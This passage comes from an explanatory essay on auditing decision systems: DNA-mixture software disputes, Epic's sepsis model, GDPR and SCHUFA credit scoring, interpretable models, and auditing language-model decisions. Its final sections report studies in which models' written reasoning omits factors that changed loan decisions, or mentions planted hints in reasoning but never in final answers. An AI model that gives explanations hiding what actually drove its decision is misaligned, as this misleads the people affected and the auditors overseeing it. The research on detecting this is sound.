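The model's error rate also excludes mistakes made before the software runs. Gill and colleagues mention Adam Scott, whom police wrongly arrested after a laboratory accidentally reused a plastic plate that had held DNA samples. If the chance of such a mix-up were one in a million, the chance of falsely linking someone to a gun would be about one in a million, even if the software's own error rate were much lower. Anderson objected that Perlin's figures ignored errors by the people running TrueAllele. Bove replied that these operators had limited discretion and that the defence could have tested for such errors.

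### Do other programs confirm the ratio?

Bove had another reason to trust the result. Cybergenetics had run the DNA profiles from Anderson and the gun through five programs by other developers, and each gave a ratio similar to TrueAllele's. This is good evidence against a coding error in TrueAllele, because several teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. It also partly answers the demand for the source code.

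Agreement between the programs is weaker evidence for assumptions that they share. All of them analysed profiles from the same laboratory, and the company whose software was in question ran the comparison. Gill and colleagues explain that the standard calculation treats the genetic markers as independent and assumes that people inherit variants in the proportions expected under random mating. It also usually compares the suspect with an unrelated person, so if the DNA came from the suspect's brother, six programs can agree on a ratio that is far too high. EuroForMix and DNAStatistX use the same statistical theory, so agreement between them tests the programming more than the theory.

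Programs also agree more closely on some samples than on others. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a review of methods for separating mixed DNA, reports that EuroForMix and STRmix matched to four significant figures on samples from one person and generally differed by less than a factor of ten on mixtures. But Gill and colleagues describe a comparison by Alladio and colleagues in which programs of the same general type differed by factors of roughly 1,000 to 10,000. Alladio and colleagues called the results "similar and convergent". Hari Iyer, a statistician at NIST, warned that differences of this size could be crucial in some cases.

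Whether a difference between two programs' likelihood ratios matters depends on the other evidence. If the prior odds that the suspect contributed to the DNA sample are 1 to 10,000, a ratio of 1,000 gives a 9% probability that the suspect contributed, while a ratio of a million gives 99%. If one program gives 10^28 and another 10^29, it doesn't matter in practice which is right.

In a test based on an old NIST exercise, EuroForMix gave a known non-contributor a likelihood ratio between about a thousand and a million, while STRmix gave a ratio of about zero. The organisers had built that person's profile from variants in the mixture, so such a close chance match would be rare in real cases. People using the same program can also get different results. When 173 participants analysed one sample with STRmix, nine wrongly excluded a true contributor because they had assumed one contributor too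 few. The others got ratios from about 20,000 to 4 million, and most of that variation came from the settings they had used to prepare the data.

### When STRmix and TrueAllele disagreed

A federal drug case in California gave researchers an unusually detailed look at one disagreement. At the defendant's request, laboratories tested two drug packages for DNA, and analysts ran both programs on one of them. Both supported the hypothesis that he had not contributed, but Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, reported that their ratios in favour of this were very different:

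| Program | Ratio in favour of non-contribution |
|---|---|
| STRmix | 24 |
| TrueAllele | 1.2 million to 16.7 million, depending on the reference population |

Thompson compared the results locus by locus. He attributed the gap to small differences in the models and their settings, in the estimated share of DNA from each person, and in the threshold below which the laboratory treats a peak as noise. He also criticised a procedure that TrueAllele used for some loci, which he considered ad hoc. In his view, such results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions", and laboratories need to test the programs on known samples that closely resemble the evidence.

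Developers of both programs replied. Perlin, Butt and Wilson blamed the input. TrueAllele had used 210 peaks across 21 loci, while STRmix, with a threshold of 40 units of peak height, had used only 24 peaks across 14 loci. They reran STRmix at different thresholds:

| Threshold (units of peak height) | Peaks used | STRmix's ratio in favour of non-contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 11 | 3.35 |
| 40 (as reported) | 24 | 24 |
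| 20 | 38 | 30.5 million |
| 10 | 54 | 4.8 million |

STRmix came much closer to TrueAllele when given more data. Perlin, Butt and Wilson also wrote that more data yielded more information, but the last two rows don't fit this as well, since adding 16 peaks made the ratio weaker. They answered the criticism that the procedure was ad hoc by citing a validation study in support of it.

The other reply, *Commentary On* (Kalafut, Curran and colleagues, 2024), came from a team that included John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers. They agreed that more similar inputs produced more similar outputs, but objected to trying different thresholds in a real case because the analyst would have several ratios and no proper way to choose among them. They argued that a laboratory should instead set its threshold according to whether the extra peaks are reliable. Thompson also wanted separate results for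 two and three contributors, whereas Kalafut and colleagues preferred to combine the possibilities in one calculation.

Everyone in this argument had some connection to the case or the software. Weir, Buckleton and colleagues (2024) report in *Population Genetic Issues for Forensic DNA Profiles* that Thompson had advised the prosecution, which wanted to exclude DNA evidence that helped the defendant. The court held a hearing but never ruled. The prosecutor dropped the more serious possession charge in exchange for a guilty plea, so the evidence was never tested at trial either.

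The gap does not prove that either program was wrong. A ratio summarises the data a program uses, and a program that ignores faint peaks can be well calibrated and still give weaker results than one that uses them. In the fraud example, a claim has a ratio of 18 when staff have checked only the first sign and 1.9 once they find the second is absent. Both ratios are correct for what the agency knew at the time. But the rerun also supports Thompson's main point. Changing one laboratory setting multiplied STRmix's ratio by about nine million, so a court that hears only the final number will not know how much it depends on that setting. To learn which program handles such faint samples better, researchers would have to test both on many similar mixtures with known contributors.

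### What NIST concluded

NIST reported in a June 2021 draft of its review that there was too little public data to assess the reliability of these methods independently. Butler and colleagues kept this finding in the final version of December 2024. After public comments, they also concluded that no overall assessment of the reliability of reported ratios was feasible, even with better public data, because no true ratio exists.

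Butler and colleagues consider probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for deciding who may have contributed to a DNA mixture, but they want laboratories to support its use in each case with tests on known samples of similar complexity. Good average results across many kinds of samples are not enough, because a program may do well on two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA but badly on a trace from four people. Butler and colleagues also found that analysts' proficiency tests mostly used samples from one person or simple two-person mixtures.

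Several laboratories invited Butler and colleagues to examine their validation studies privately. The team declined because readers would then have had to trust NIST instead of the laboratories. It asked for public data in a standard format so that anyone could check the claims. Access to the software is also a problem. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Probabilistic Genotyping* (2024), the forensic consultant Norah Rudin said that the cost and secrecy of commercial programs had prevented truly independent testing.

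Courts have disagreed about how much this matters. In 2024, a federal appeals court relied largely on NIST's draft in ruling that a trial judge's failure to hold a reliability hearing on STRmix was not harmless. In *Anderson*, Bove pointed out that the final version had dropped the draft's concern about a lack of accepted criteria for complex, low-level mixtures. He acknowledged that the final version still found too little public data for an independent assessment, but said federal law does not require one to establish reliability. Eight of TrueAllele's 42 validation studies had passed peer review, and he gave little weight to the fact that Perlin had helped write seven of them. The Federal Judicial Center's guide for judges, *Probabilistic Genotyping Systems for Low-Quality and Mixture Forensic Samples*, is closer to NIST's position. It warns that the software always reports a result, however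 poor the sample, and says validation should match the sample's quality and complexity.

In April 2026, however, Cybergenetics announced a paper in which its own scientists argue that laboratories can validate these methods without samples whose contributors are known (Cybergenetics, 2026). A developer can check whether a program's ratios are consistent with its own model without such samples, but has to compare the model with mixtures from known contributors to learn whether it describes real mixtures.

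### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals can check predictions more directly, because they eventually learn which patients became ill. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, sold a model that used patients' records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but few outsiders had tested the model.

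Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared its scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured an AUC of only 0.63 and also found poor calibration. At the alert threshold they examined, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
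| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had it. Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. The researchers needed only the scores, the outcomes and a definition of sepsis to discover the problem, so they could do it without the code.

The definition of sepsis and the timing of the predictions explain part of the gap. Epic defined the onset of sepsis partly by when treatment started, and the model used antibiotic orders as an input. The model could therefore score well by recognising patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, tested this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The AUC was 0.87 when they included predictions from the whole hospital stay,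 but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, it was 0.53, barely better than chance.

In 2022, the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data. The 2021 results therefore do not describe the newer version. A hospital that trains its own version can't rely on another hospital's results and has to compare the predictions with what happens to its own patients.

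## Is a score that people can recalculate the answer?

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. Yet the information the bureau gave her, including a score, showed very good credit. The bureau told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

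Her attempt to find out more led to a 2025 European Court of Justice ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 bars organisations from making decisions with legal or similarly serious effects by computer alone, unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. If an organisation relies on the contract or the person's agreement, the person can give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

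The court had already ruled in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, in December 2023. According to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, the ruling means that a score that largely determines whether someone gets a contract is itself an automated decision. The court therefore rejected the argument that a credit bureau only supplies a number and the phone company makes the decision.

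### What the woman needed, and what the court gave her

An Austrian federal court decided in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not explaining the score, or at least by not justifying its silence. The bureau disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, considered the matter closed. When the woman challenged this, a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out exactly what the bureau owed her. According to the European Court of Justice, the expert listed:

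- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the bureau had given her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value
- a list of scores that the bureau had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers

The first four items would let her recalculate her score. The fifth would let her check that the bureau had disclosed the real formula, which her own score can't prove. In the fraud scorecard, a claim with both warning signs scores −46 + 29 + 29 = 12. An agency could falsely say that the signs were worth 40 and 18 points, which also gives −46 + 40 + 18 = 12. Other people's scores could be used to detect this. If staff have found the first sign in someone's claim but have not checked for the second, the claim scores −17 on the real card and −6 on the invented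 one.

The judges in Luxembourg did not adopt the list. They held that the woman had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could easily understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The Vienna court could decide that it was enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If that court confirmed that the result Dun & Bradstreet sent her differed from the one used to refuse her the contract, the company also had to explain the difference.

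The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

This is a reasonable standard for the person affected, but a reviewer needs different information. Suppose the benefits agency tells the claimant that her probability of fraud would have been 1.9% instead of 76.6% if her address had matched the second register. She would then know which record to dispute, but a reviewer still wouldn't know whether the two registers tend to be wrong about the same people, which was the model's real fault. To find out, the reviewer needs records of many other claims and the formula that the judges considered unhelpful to a layperson. The ruling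 lets an authority or court see such material when a company objects to disclosing it, but the purpose is to decide what one person may know, and the ruling does not require anyone to audit the model.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA, which says it holds data on about 68 million people in Germany, has gone further than the ruling requires in one respect, by publishing a score simple enough to work out by hand. The score, introduced in March 2026, runs from 100 to 999 and will replace six separate scores for different industries.

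IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?* reports that the number of criteria fell from 250 to twelve. *The new SCHUFA score*, by BBVA, a bank that uses the new score, also gives a figure of about 250 data points. The reduction may be smaller for any one score, since The Paypers, a payments news site, reported that the old score for banks used 17 parameters.

SCHUFA says that people can now calculate their score from their own data without any knowledge of statistics. The example here is an invented woman who has always paid her bills. She has had a current account with an overdraft for ten years and has no credit card, loans or mortgage. Three months ago she moved house and opened a second current account. In the past year, two shops outside the banking sector have checked her credit, more than 28 days apart. The points for three of the criteria below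 come from Expatica's guide for foreign residents, and the rest come from SCHUFA.

| Criterion | Her situation | Her points | Maximum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | None | 264 | 264 | SCHUFA |
| Oldest bank contract | Ten years | 49 | 69 | SCHUFA |
| Oldest credit card | No card | 24 | 81 | SCHUFA |
| Time at current address | Three months | 0 | 94 | SCHUFA |
| Most recent credit line | None | 36 | 36 | Expatica |
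| Account and card inquiries, past year | One | 82 | 117 | SCHUFA |
| Inquiries outside banking, past year | Two | 71 | 99 | SCHUFA |
| Instalment loans taken out, past year | None | 66 | 66 | Expatica |
| Longest remaining loan term | No loan | 61 | 61 | Expatica |
| Credit status | No instalment loan | 9 | 19 | SCHUFA |
| Mortgage | None | 0 | 55 | SCHUFA |
| Identity check | Done | 38 | 38 | SCHUFA |
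| **Total** | | **700** | **999** | |

According to Expatica, a score of 700 is "acceptable" and "good" starts at 709. The woman can also see what would have changed her result. Without the second account she would have 735 points, and if she had stayed at an address where she had lived for ten years, she would have 763. The judges in the Austrian case suggested that this kind of information might be enough, and she can work it out herself.

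She needs the small print as well as the table. According to SCHUFA, someone who has lived at an address for a year and 30 days is still in the category for seven months or more, and moves up only the next day. The Austrian expert asked for exact intervals because details like this can explain a discrepancy.

A person with an unpaid default gets no score, and SCHUFA instead tells the company that a default exists. Once the debt is settled, the person gets 100 points for this criterion instead of 264, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two.

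The calculation helps the woman only if the company that turned her down used the new score. SCHUFA says about 25% of the companies that bought its industry scores use the new one, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. It expects about 50% of all customers and 25 of the largest 100 to have switched by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before they switch, so SCHUFA is giving companies until the end of 2028. Until then, she could correctly calculate 700 and still be refused a loan because of an older score she can't calculate.

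### Why 94 points for an address?

Recalculating a score is a useful check on the addition and the input data. If SCHUFA had the wrong date for the woman's move, she could see how many points she had lost because of the error. But she can't tell from the table why 20 years at one address is worth 94 points, or whether time at an address should count at all.

In the fraud scorecard, the 29 points for a warning sign stand for a likelihood ratio of 18, which a reviewer can check against records of past claims. SCHUFA publishes no such meaning for its points. It says it gave up percentages "for the sake of clarity", so the woman does not know what probability of default a score of 700 represents. An auditor could test whether people with higher scores default less often, but could not test calibration without a stated probability to compare with the outcomes.

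SCHUFA gives reasons for its criteria. It says that people who have recently moved run into payment difficulties more often, and that people with mortgages default less often because banks examine them closely and their finances are usually stable. These claims are plausible, but SCHUFA's descriptions of the criteria don't include the default rates needed to check them or compare the new score's accuracy with that of the old ones. To measure any accuracy lost through the simplification, SCHUFA or an independent researcher would have to calculate the new and old scores for the same people on the same date, then see who defaulted.

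The woman also can't do a full sensitivity analysis. She can alter her own data and see how the total changes, but she can't find out what the points would have been if SCHUFA had used different past customers, a different definition of default or a different set of criteria.

### The complaints, and SCHUFA's answers

vzbv examined detailed case reports that local consumer advice centres had collected between March and May 2026. The centres select particularly striking cases for these reports, so vzbv warns that they show nothing about how common the problems are.

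Many of the people in the reports saw their ratings fall when the system changed, although their finances had not changed. One had more than €300,000 in cash and no debts but scored 695. Such cases don't prove that the new score is less accurate. SCHUFA says that the old and new scores are not directly comparable, and a single customer who pays reliably can't refute a statistical prediction. But the score of 695 does show a limit of the twelve criteria, none of which measures income or savings. A lender can ask about those separately, but a shop that only looks at the score will not know about them.

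Others thought that the criteria punished sensible behaviour. People may lose points for switching to a cheaper bank or moving for work. SCHUFA answers that it has reduced one such effect, that of inquiries. Several inquiries within 28 days count only once, and SCHUFA says that inquiries now make up around 20% of the score, compared with 40% of the old bank score. This roughly matches the published points, where the two inquiry criteria are worth up to 216 of 999. According to vzbv, SCHUFA also says it is working on how to treat customers who change contracts, because data protection rules may prevent it from using old contracts indefinitely.

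A 22-year-old complained that the score treated normal features of being young as risks. SCHUFA says that age, sex, origin and name are not criteria, according to the German consumer finance publisher Biallo (2026). None of these is on the list, but several of the listed criteria measure how long something has lasted. A 22-year-old who opened an account at 18 gets 23 of the 69 possible points for it and has to wait until he is 38 to get all 69. Publishing the points makes this easy to see. Whether it is unfair depends partly on how often young people with short histories default, which the points do not show.

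The most troubling complaints concern corrections. One person found that SCHUFA had recorded the wrong length of time at his address, but SCHUFA would correct it only if he paid for an official certificate of residence. Others asked for reasons and got a general description of the system or no reply. These people could see a problem by using the published table but had no easy way to fix it.

### Rudin's case for models that people can read

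Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the strongest general case for systems like SCHUFA's. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that developers should build a model people can understand, rather than build a complicated one and add a second program to explain it.

Her main objection to the second program is that its explanations can't be fully faithful. If they matched the original model in every case, nobody would need the original. If they match it in 90% of cases, they are wrong in the other 10%, and a reader doesn't know which ones are wrong. A scorecard avoids this problem because the list of points is the calculation.

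Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models must be less accurate. This may be so for raw images or sound, she accepts, but she finds little difference on many problems where the data consist of meaningful facts, such as the number of past convictions. Her best-known example comes from the data ProPublica used to examine COMPAS. She and her colleagues found that three rules were about as accurate as that program. They predict a new arrest within two years for:

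- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

A study of medical data found a similar result. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Their model adds up a separate curve for each factor, plus a few for pairs of factors, so a doctor can inspect every part. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees and is very hard to read. Plain logistic regression scored 0.843.

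Being able to read the model mattered more than these small differences. The model had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the records because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed some asthma patients. A doctor looking at the curve for asthma would notice the problem at once and could remove it. The accuracy figures would not have revealed it, since the test records contained the same pattern.

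The evidence from lending is less favourable. In 2015, Stefan Lessmann, Bart Baesens and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight sets of credit data. Several, including random forests, predicted defaults significantly better than logistic regression, the usual basis for scorecards. Even a modest improvement can be worth a lot of money across millions of loans, and can mean that lenders turn down fewer reliable borrowers. Rudin could answer that logistic regression is not the best readable model available. A lender would have to test several readable models on its own data to know how much accuracy it would lose by using one.

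### What a readable model doesn't solve

People may also fail to notice mistakes in a model they can read. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), with participants who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Those who saw a simple model whose workings were displayed were better at predicting its estimates, but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. The participants were members of the public, not auditors with a test plan, so the result tells us more about what a borrower would notice than about what a professional reviewer would.

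A readable model can also be objectionable. The first of the three rules above counts a young man's age and sex against him even if he has never been arrested before. Anyone can see that and argue about it, which is an advantage over COMPAS, but being able to read the rule does not settle whether a court should use it.

Developers often object that people will game a published model. Suppose fraudsters learn that a mismatched address counts against them, and half of those who would have had a mismatch make their addresses match. Mismatches then appear in 45% of fraudulent claims instead of 90%, but still appear in 5% of honest claims because some honest people have moved. The true probability that a claim with a mismatch is fraudulent falls from 15.4% to 8.3%, but the model still reports 15.4%. It therefore overestimates the probability of fraud for honest people with mismatched addresses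 and underestimates it for the fraudsters who adapted.

Credit scores differ because lenders want people to change some of the behaviour that the scores measure. Rudin argues that people who try to improve their credit score should become better borrowers if the score is well designed. SCHUFA advises people to pay their bills on time and to take out one large loan instead of several small ones. It also advises them to arrange new accounts and cards within a short period, because inquiries within 28 days count only once. Paying bills on time makes a borrower a better risk, but moving two applications closer together raises the score without making the borrower any more likely to repay.

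SCHUFA therefore has to keep checking whether each criterion still predicts defaults now that everyone knows how many points it is worth. A secret model would need the same checks, since fraudsters and borrowers can learn a good deal by trial and error, but publication makes the checks more urgent. An agency could reasonably keep a fraud model's points from the public and show them to an independent reviewer.

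### The reasons American lenders must give

American law instead requires a lender that rejects an applicant to state its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This requirement comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it. The lender can't just say that her score was too low. If it used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored, even if their connection with creditworthiness isn't obvious to her. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Lenders usually choose the reasons from a standard list, so people call them reason codes.

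Choosing the four is less simple than it sounds, because the lender needs something to compare the applicant with. One method in the commentary is to find the factors on which she fell furthest below the average for people who just passed. Suppose an American lender used SCHUFA's points with a cut-off of 709, and rejected the woman with 700. The averages in this table are invented:

| Criterion | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Below that average | Below the maximum |
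|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at address | 0 | 40 | 40 | 94 |
| Inquiries outside banking | 71 | 85 | 14 | 28 |
| Account and card inquiries | 82 | 90 | 8 | 35 |
| Credit card | 24 | 30 | 6 | 57 |
| Mortgage | 0 | 5 | 5 | 55 |

The lender would name her recent move first and the shops' inquiries second if it used the commentary's method. If it measured from the maximum instead, it would name the lack of a long-held credit card second and the lack of a mortgage third, and every number in both lists would be correct.

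The second list could also lead her to make things worse, because it shows what counted against her, not necessarily what she should do next. Suppose she then got a credit card more than 28 days after opening her new account. A new card is worth no points for the first six months, so she would lose the 24 she has for not owning one. She would lose another 38 because the application would be her second inquiry of the year. Her score would fall from 700 to 638, which is in the lowest of the four bands. Even after a year, the card would be worth only 23 points, one fewer than having none.

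The American duty has practical advantages over the European one. It covers decisions by people as well as by computers, and the applicant doesn't have to prove that the decision was automated. It is also quicker than the European route, where the Austrian woman won her case in 2019 and was still trying to enforce the judgment in 2025. But an American lender doesn't have to disclose the points or explain how the system combined the applicant's data, so the applicant usually can't check that the four reasons are the right ones. A regulator or auditor with access to the scorecard could check by recalculating the ranking for a sample of rejected applicants.

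### Changes to the European rules

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22. The proposal would clarify that a company may treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. It would also let companies refuse access requests they can show are abusive, for example because the person wants the data for a purpose other than protecting it. People who request their data to prepare for a lawsuit against a lender might then have to argue about their motives first.

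From November 2026, a new section of Germany's data protection act, § 37a, will also regulate transparency in credit scoring and the data that scores may use. vzbv welcomes the section but wants lawmakers to clarify, among other things, how to ensure the quality and validity of the data and models behind a score, and whether the new rules will cover every credit score that companies buy.

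## Can a decision made with a language model be audited in the same way?

Anyone who doubts one of SCHUFA's criteria can at least see how many points it is worth. Suppose the benefits agency replaces its fraud model with a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate more text. The agency gives it each claimant's file and asks for a probability of fraud and the reasons. For one claimant, the program returns "77%" and a paragraph about two mismatched addresses.

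The language model's output looks like the older system's result, but a reviewer has much less to check. Nobody entered a prior of 1% or a table in which 5% of honest claims show a mismatch. The model contains billions of numbers, and a reviewer can't identify which of them represent these probabilities, compare them with past claims or change them to see how far the result moves. The reviewer can vary only the file and the wording of the question. MYCIN's traces replayed the rules the program had applied, but a language model generates its reasons as it generates any other text, so they may leave out what produced the answer.

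### Does the written reasoning report what produced the decision?

One test is to change a single fact in the file and see whether the decision changes and whether the reasoning mentions that fact. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this test for hiring, loans and university admissions. They used seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and all seven wrote out their reasoning before deciding.

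For each task, a separate language model read 30 sample files and proposed factors that might influence a decision. Software then wrote two versions of many files, differing only in one factor, and the model under test decided both. The researchers looked at the pairs that received different decisions. They reported a factor if it pushed decisions in one direction more often than chance could explain and the model cited it in no more than 30% of those cases.

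In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than other applicants with the same finances. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases in which the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and decided that good credit outweighed it in the other. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google, gave a 4.8-point advantage to applications that suggested good English and a 4.4-point advantage to formally written ones. Every unmentioned gender effect favoured women, and every unmentioned ethnic effect favoured minorities, so an auditor who looked only for discrimination against these groups would have missed all of these effects.

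The method can also miss biases. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, they detected 85% of the biases. They can test only factors that the first model proposes. Rewriting a file may also change more than the intended factor, and the researchers discarded 42% of the proposed factors for that reason.

What an auditor can learn also depends on which text the agency keeps, because many models write out long reasoning before a short final answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports experiments that planted hints to the answer. A rough keyword count found that the open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its final answers. Two more careful methods of judging faithfulness gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%, so a single faithfulness percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

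*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such tests are too harsh, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Its experiments used three small models and hints such as a remark that a Stanford professor preferred a particular answer. If the agency's model marks people down for informal English, a claimant would need to know that, even though leaving it out of the reasoning is different from giving a false reason.

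There is also evidence that a model's explanations contain useful information about its behavior. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict how a model would behave in related cases. They were right 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more often when they could read its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. An auditor can use written reasoning to decide what to test next, but shouldn't accept it as a record of how the model reached its decision.

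### When a true reason is not enough

If an agency uses fixed rules to make a decision and a language model only to write the letter explaining it, the explanation can be true and still mislead. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for American public housing with assets above $100,000 and a suitable home of its own. Either fact is enough for a refusal. The explanation from Gemma-4-12B included only the assets, so a family that followed it would reduce its assets, apply again and be refused again.

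Arunkumar V collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models, covering benefit rules and rules for access to computer systems. Because the rules were explicit, software could work out whether changing the facts an explanation cited could ever reverse the decision. Some refusals had several grounds, and 17,859 explanations of these refusals correctly gave at least one complete ground. For 37% of those explanations, the applicant would still have been refused after changing the cited facts.

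The most capable models did much better. Five of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, cited enough grounds for the applicant to reapply successfully in 92% to 99% of refusals with several grounds. But most of the stronger models and settings fell below 80% when there were four or more independent grounds. Asking for every ground helped the weaker models. An agency with explicit rules can more safely generate the list of grounds from those rules and use the language model only to put the list into sentences.

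### Do the probabilities fit together?

A reviewer can check whether a language model's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, without knowing which claims are fraudulent. If the model gives a 77% probability that a claim is fraudulent and, when asked separately, a 40% probability that it is honest, at least one answer is wrong, because the two should add up to 100%.

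In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability and no text. They used 160 short passages, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label, they asked in separate requests whether it applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. They put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, and obtained its probabilities in two ways.

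| Source of the probability | Average distance of the sum from 100% | Pairs with both answers on the same side of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 6.4 points | 32 of 480 |
| Qwen, stated in its reply | 12.2 points | 57 of 480 |
| Qwen, from the chance that its first word is "yes" or "no" | 29.3 points | 200 of 480 |

In nearly all of the 200 pairs in the last row, Qwen gave both the statement and its opposite a probability below 50%. An agency that used those probabilities with a 50% threshold could reverse a decision by adding the word "not" to its question. Jev was more consistent, but its probabilities for the three labels still added up to 114% on average. Random variation between identical requests accounted for only about a fifth of its error on the paired questions.

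Jev gives no reasons, so an auditor has to examine it from the outside. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes how to do this by hiding different combinations of words in the input and measuring how the probability changes. This is the nearest equivalent to a sensitivity analysis when there is no table to change.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures the incoherence of a model's probabilities by the guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against them. A set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens is called a Dutch book. In one example, a model gave a 40.00% probability that a share's return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the next range and 81.67% for the two combined. The combined probability should have been the sum of the other two, 78.33%. If each bet pays $1 when the return falls in its range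 and is priced at the model's probability, someone can buy the first two bets for 78.33 cents and sell the third for 81.67 cents. The payouts on the bets bought and sold always cancel, leaving a certain profit of 3.34 cents.

In one study, 15 models answered 14 questions about the next day's return in each of 100 cases. The profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting a model's incoherent answers averaged 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B and 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, but Brier scores across all the models ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so an auditor who measured only accuracy would hardly have noticed how much the models differed in coherence. Irrelevant details in the question could make a model's incoherence about ten times worse.

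A program can also follow one rule and break another. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 never rated a combination of events as more probable than one of its parts. But in 29% of tests where the probability should have consistently risen or fallen as some factor increased, it moved the wrong way.

### The newest models

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on a harder rule. In the fraud example, the probability that a claim shows the first sign has to equal the sum over fraudulent and honest claims:

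0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.85%

Potash gave the models short records, such as an inspection log from which they had to infer which of three faults a machine had. He asked for the overall probability and each part of the sum in separate conversations. On 90 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its own sums by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had the largest gap, equivalent to about nine points for a probability near 50%.

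All seven models were nearly exact on the simpler problems when the records stated every number. They were less exact when the records used words such as "usually" or when the answer depended on several linked claims. Most benefit files look more like these harder cases. Longer reasoning was not associated with better coherence.

Because Potash built the records himself, he knew the correct probabilities and could measure accuracy too. GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest average error, enough to turn a correct answer of 50% into about 58%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the largest, enough to turn it into about 67%. Part of the error comes from translating vague words into numbers, and people also differ in how they do that. But GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were about four times further from the correct probabilities than from its own sums, so an auditor can't take its consistency as proof of accuracy.

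In every model, the answers that were least consistent with each other also tended to be the least accurate. An agency could ask the model a few related questions about each claim and send the claim to a person if the answers conflicted. Potash's study is small, was done by one researcher, and does not test calibration on real cases.

### Putting the calculation back

Another solution is to have the language model extract facts from the documents and a separate probability model calculate the result. In the fraud example, the language model would read the claimant's letters and record each warning sign as present, absent or not mentioned. The Bayesian network would then calculate 76.6% from its published tables, and a reviewer could again question the 5%, the threshold and the missing arrow between the signs. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a design of this kind, which combines language-model factors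 with explicit Bayesian inference, and recommends routine audits of the factors and of the structure the system infers.

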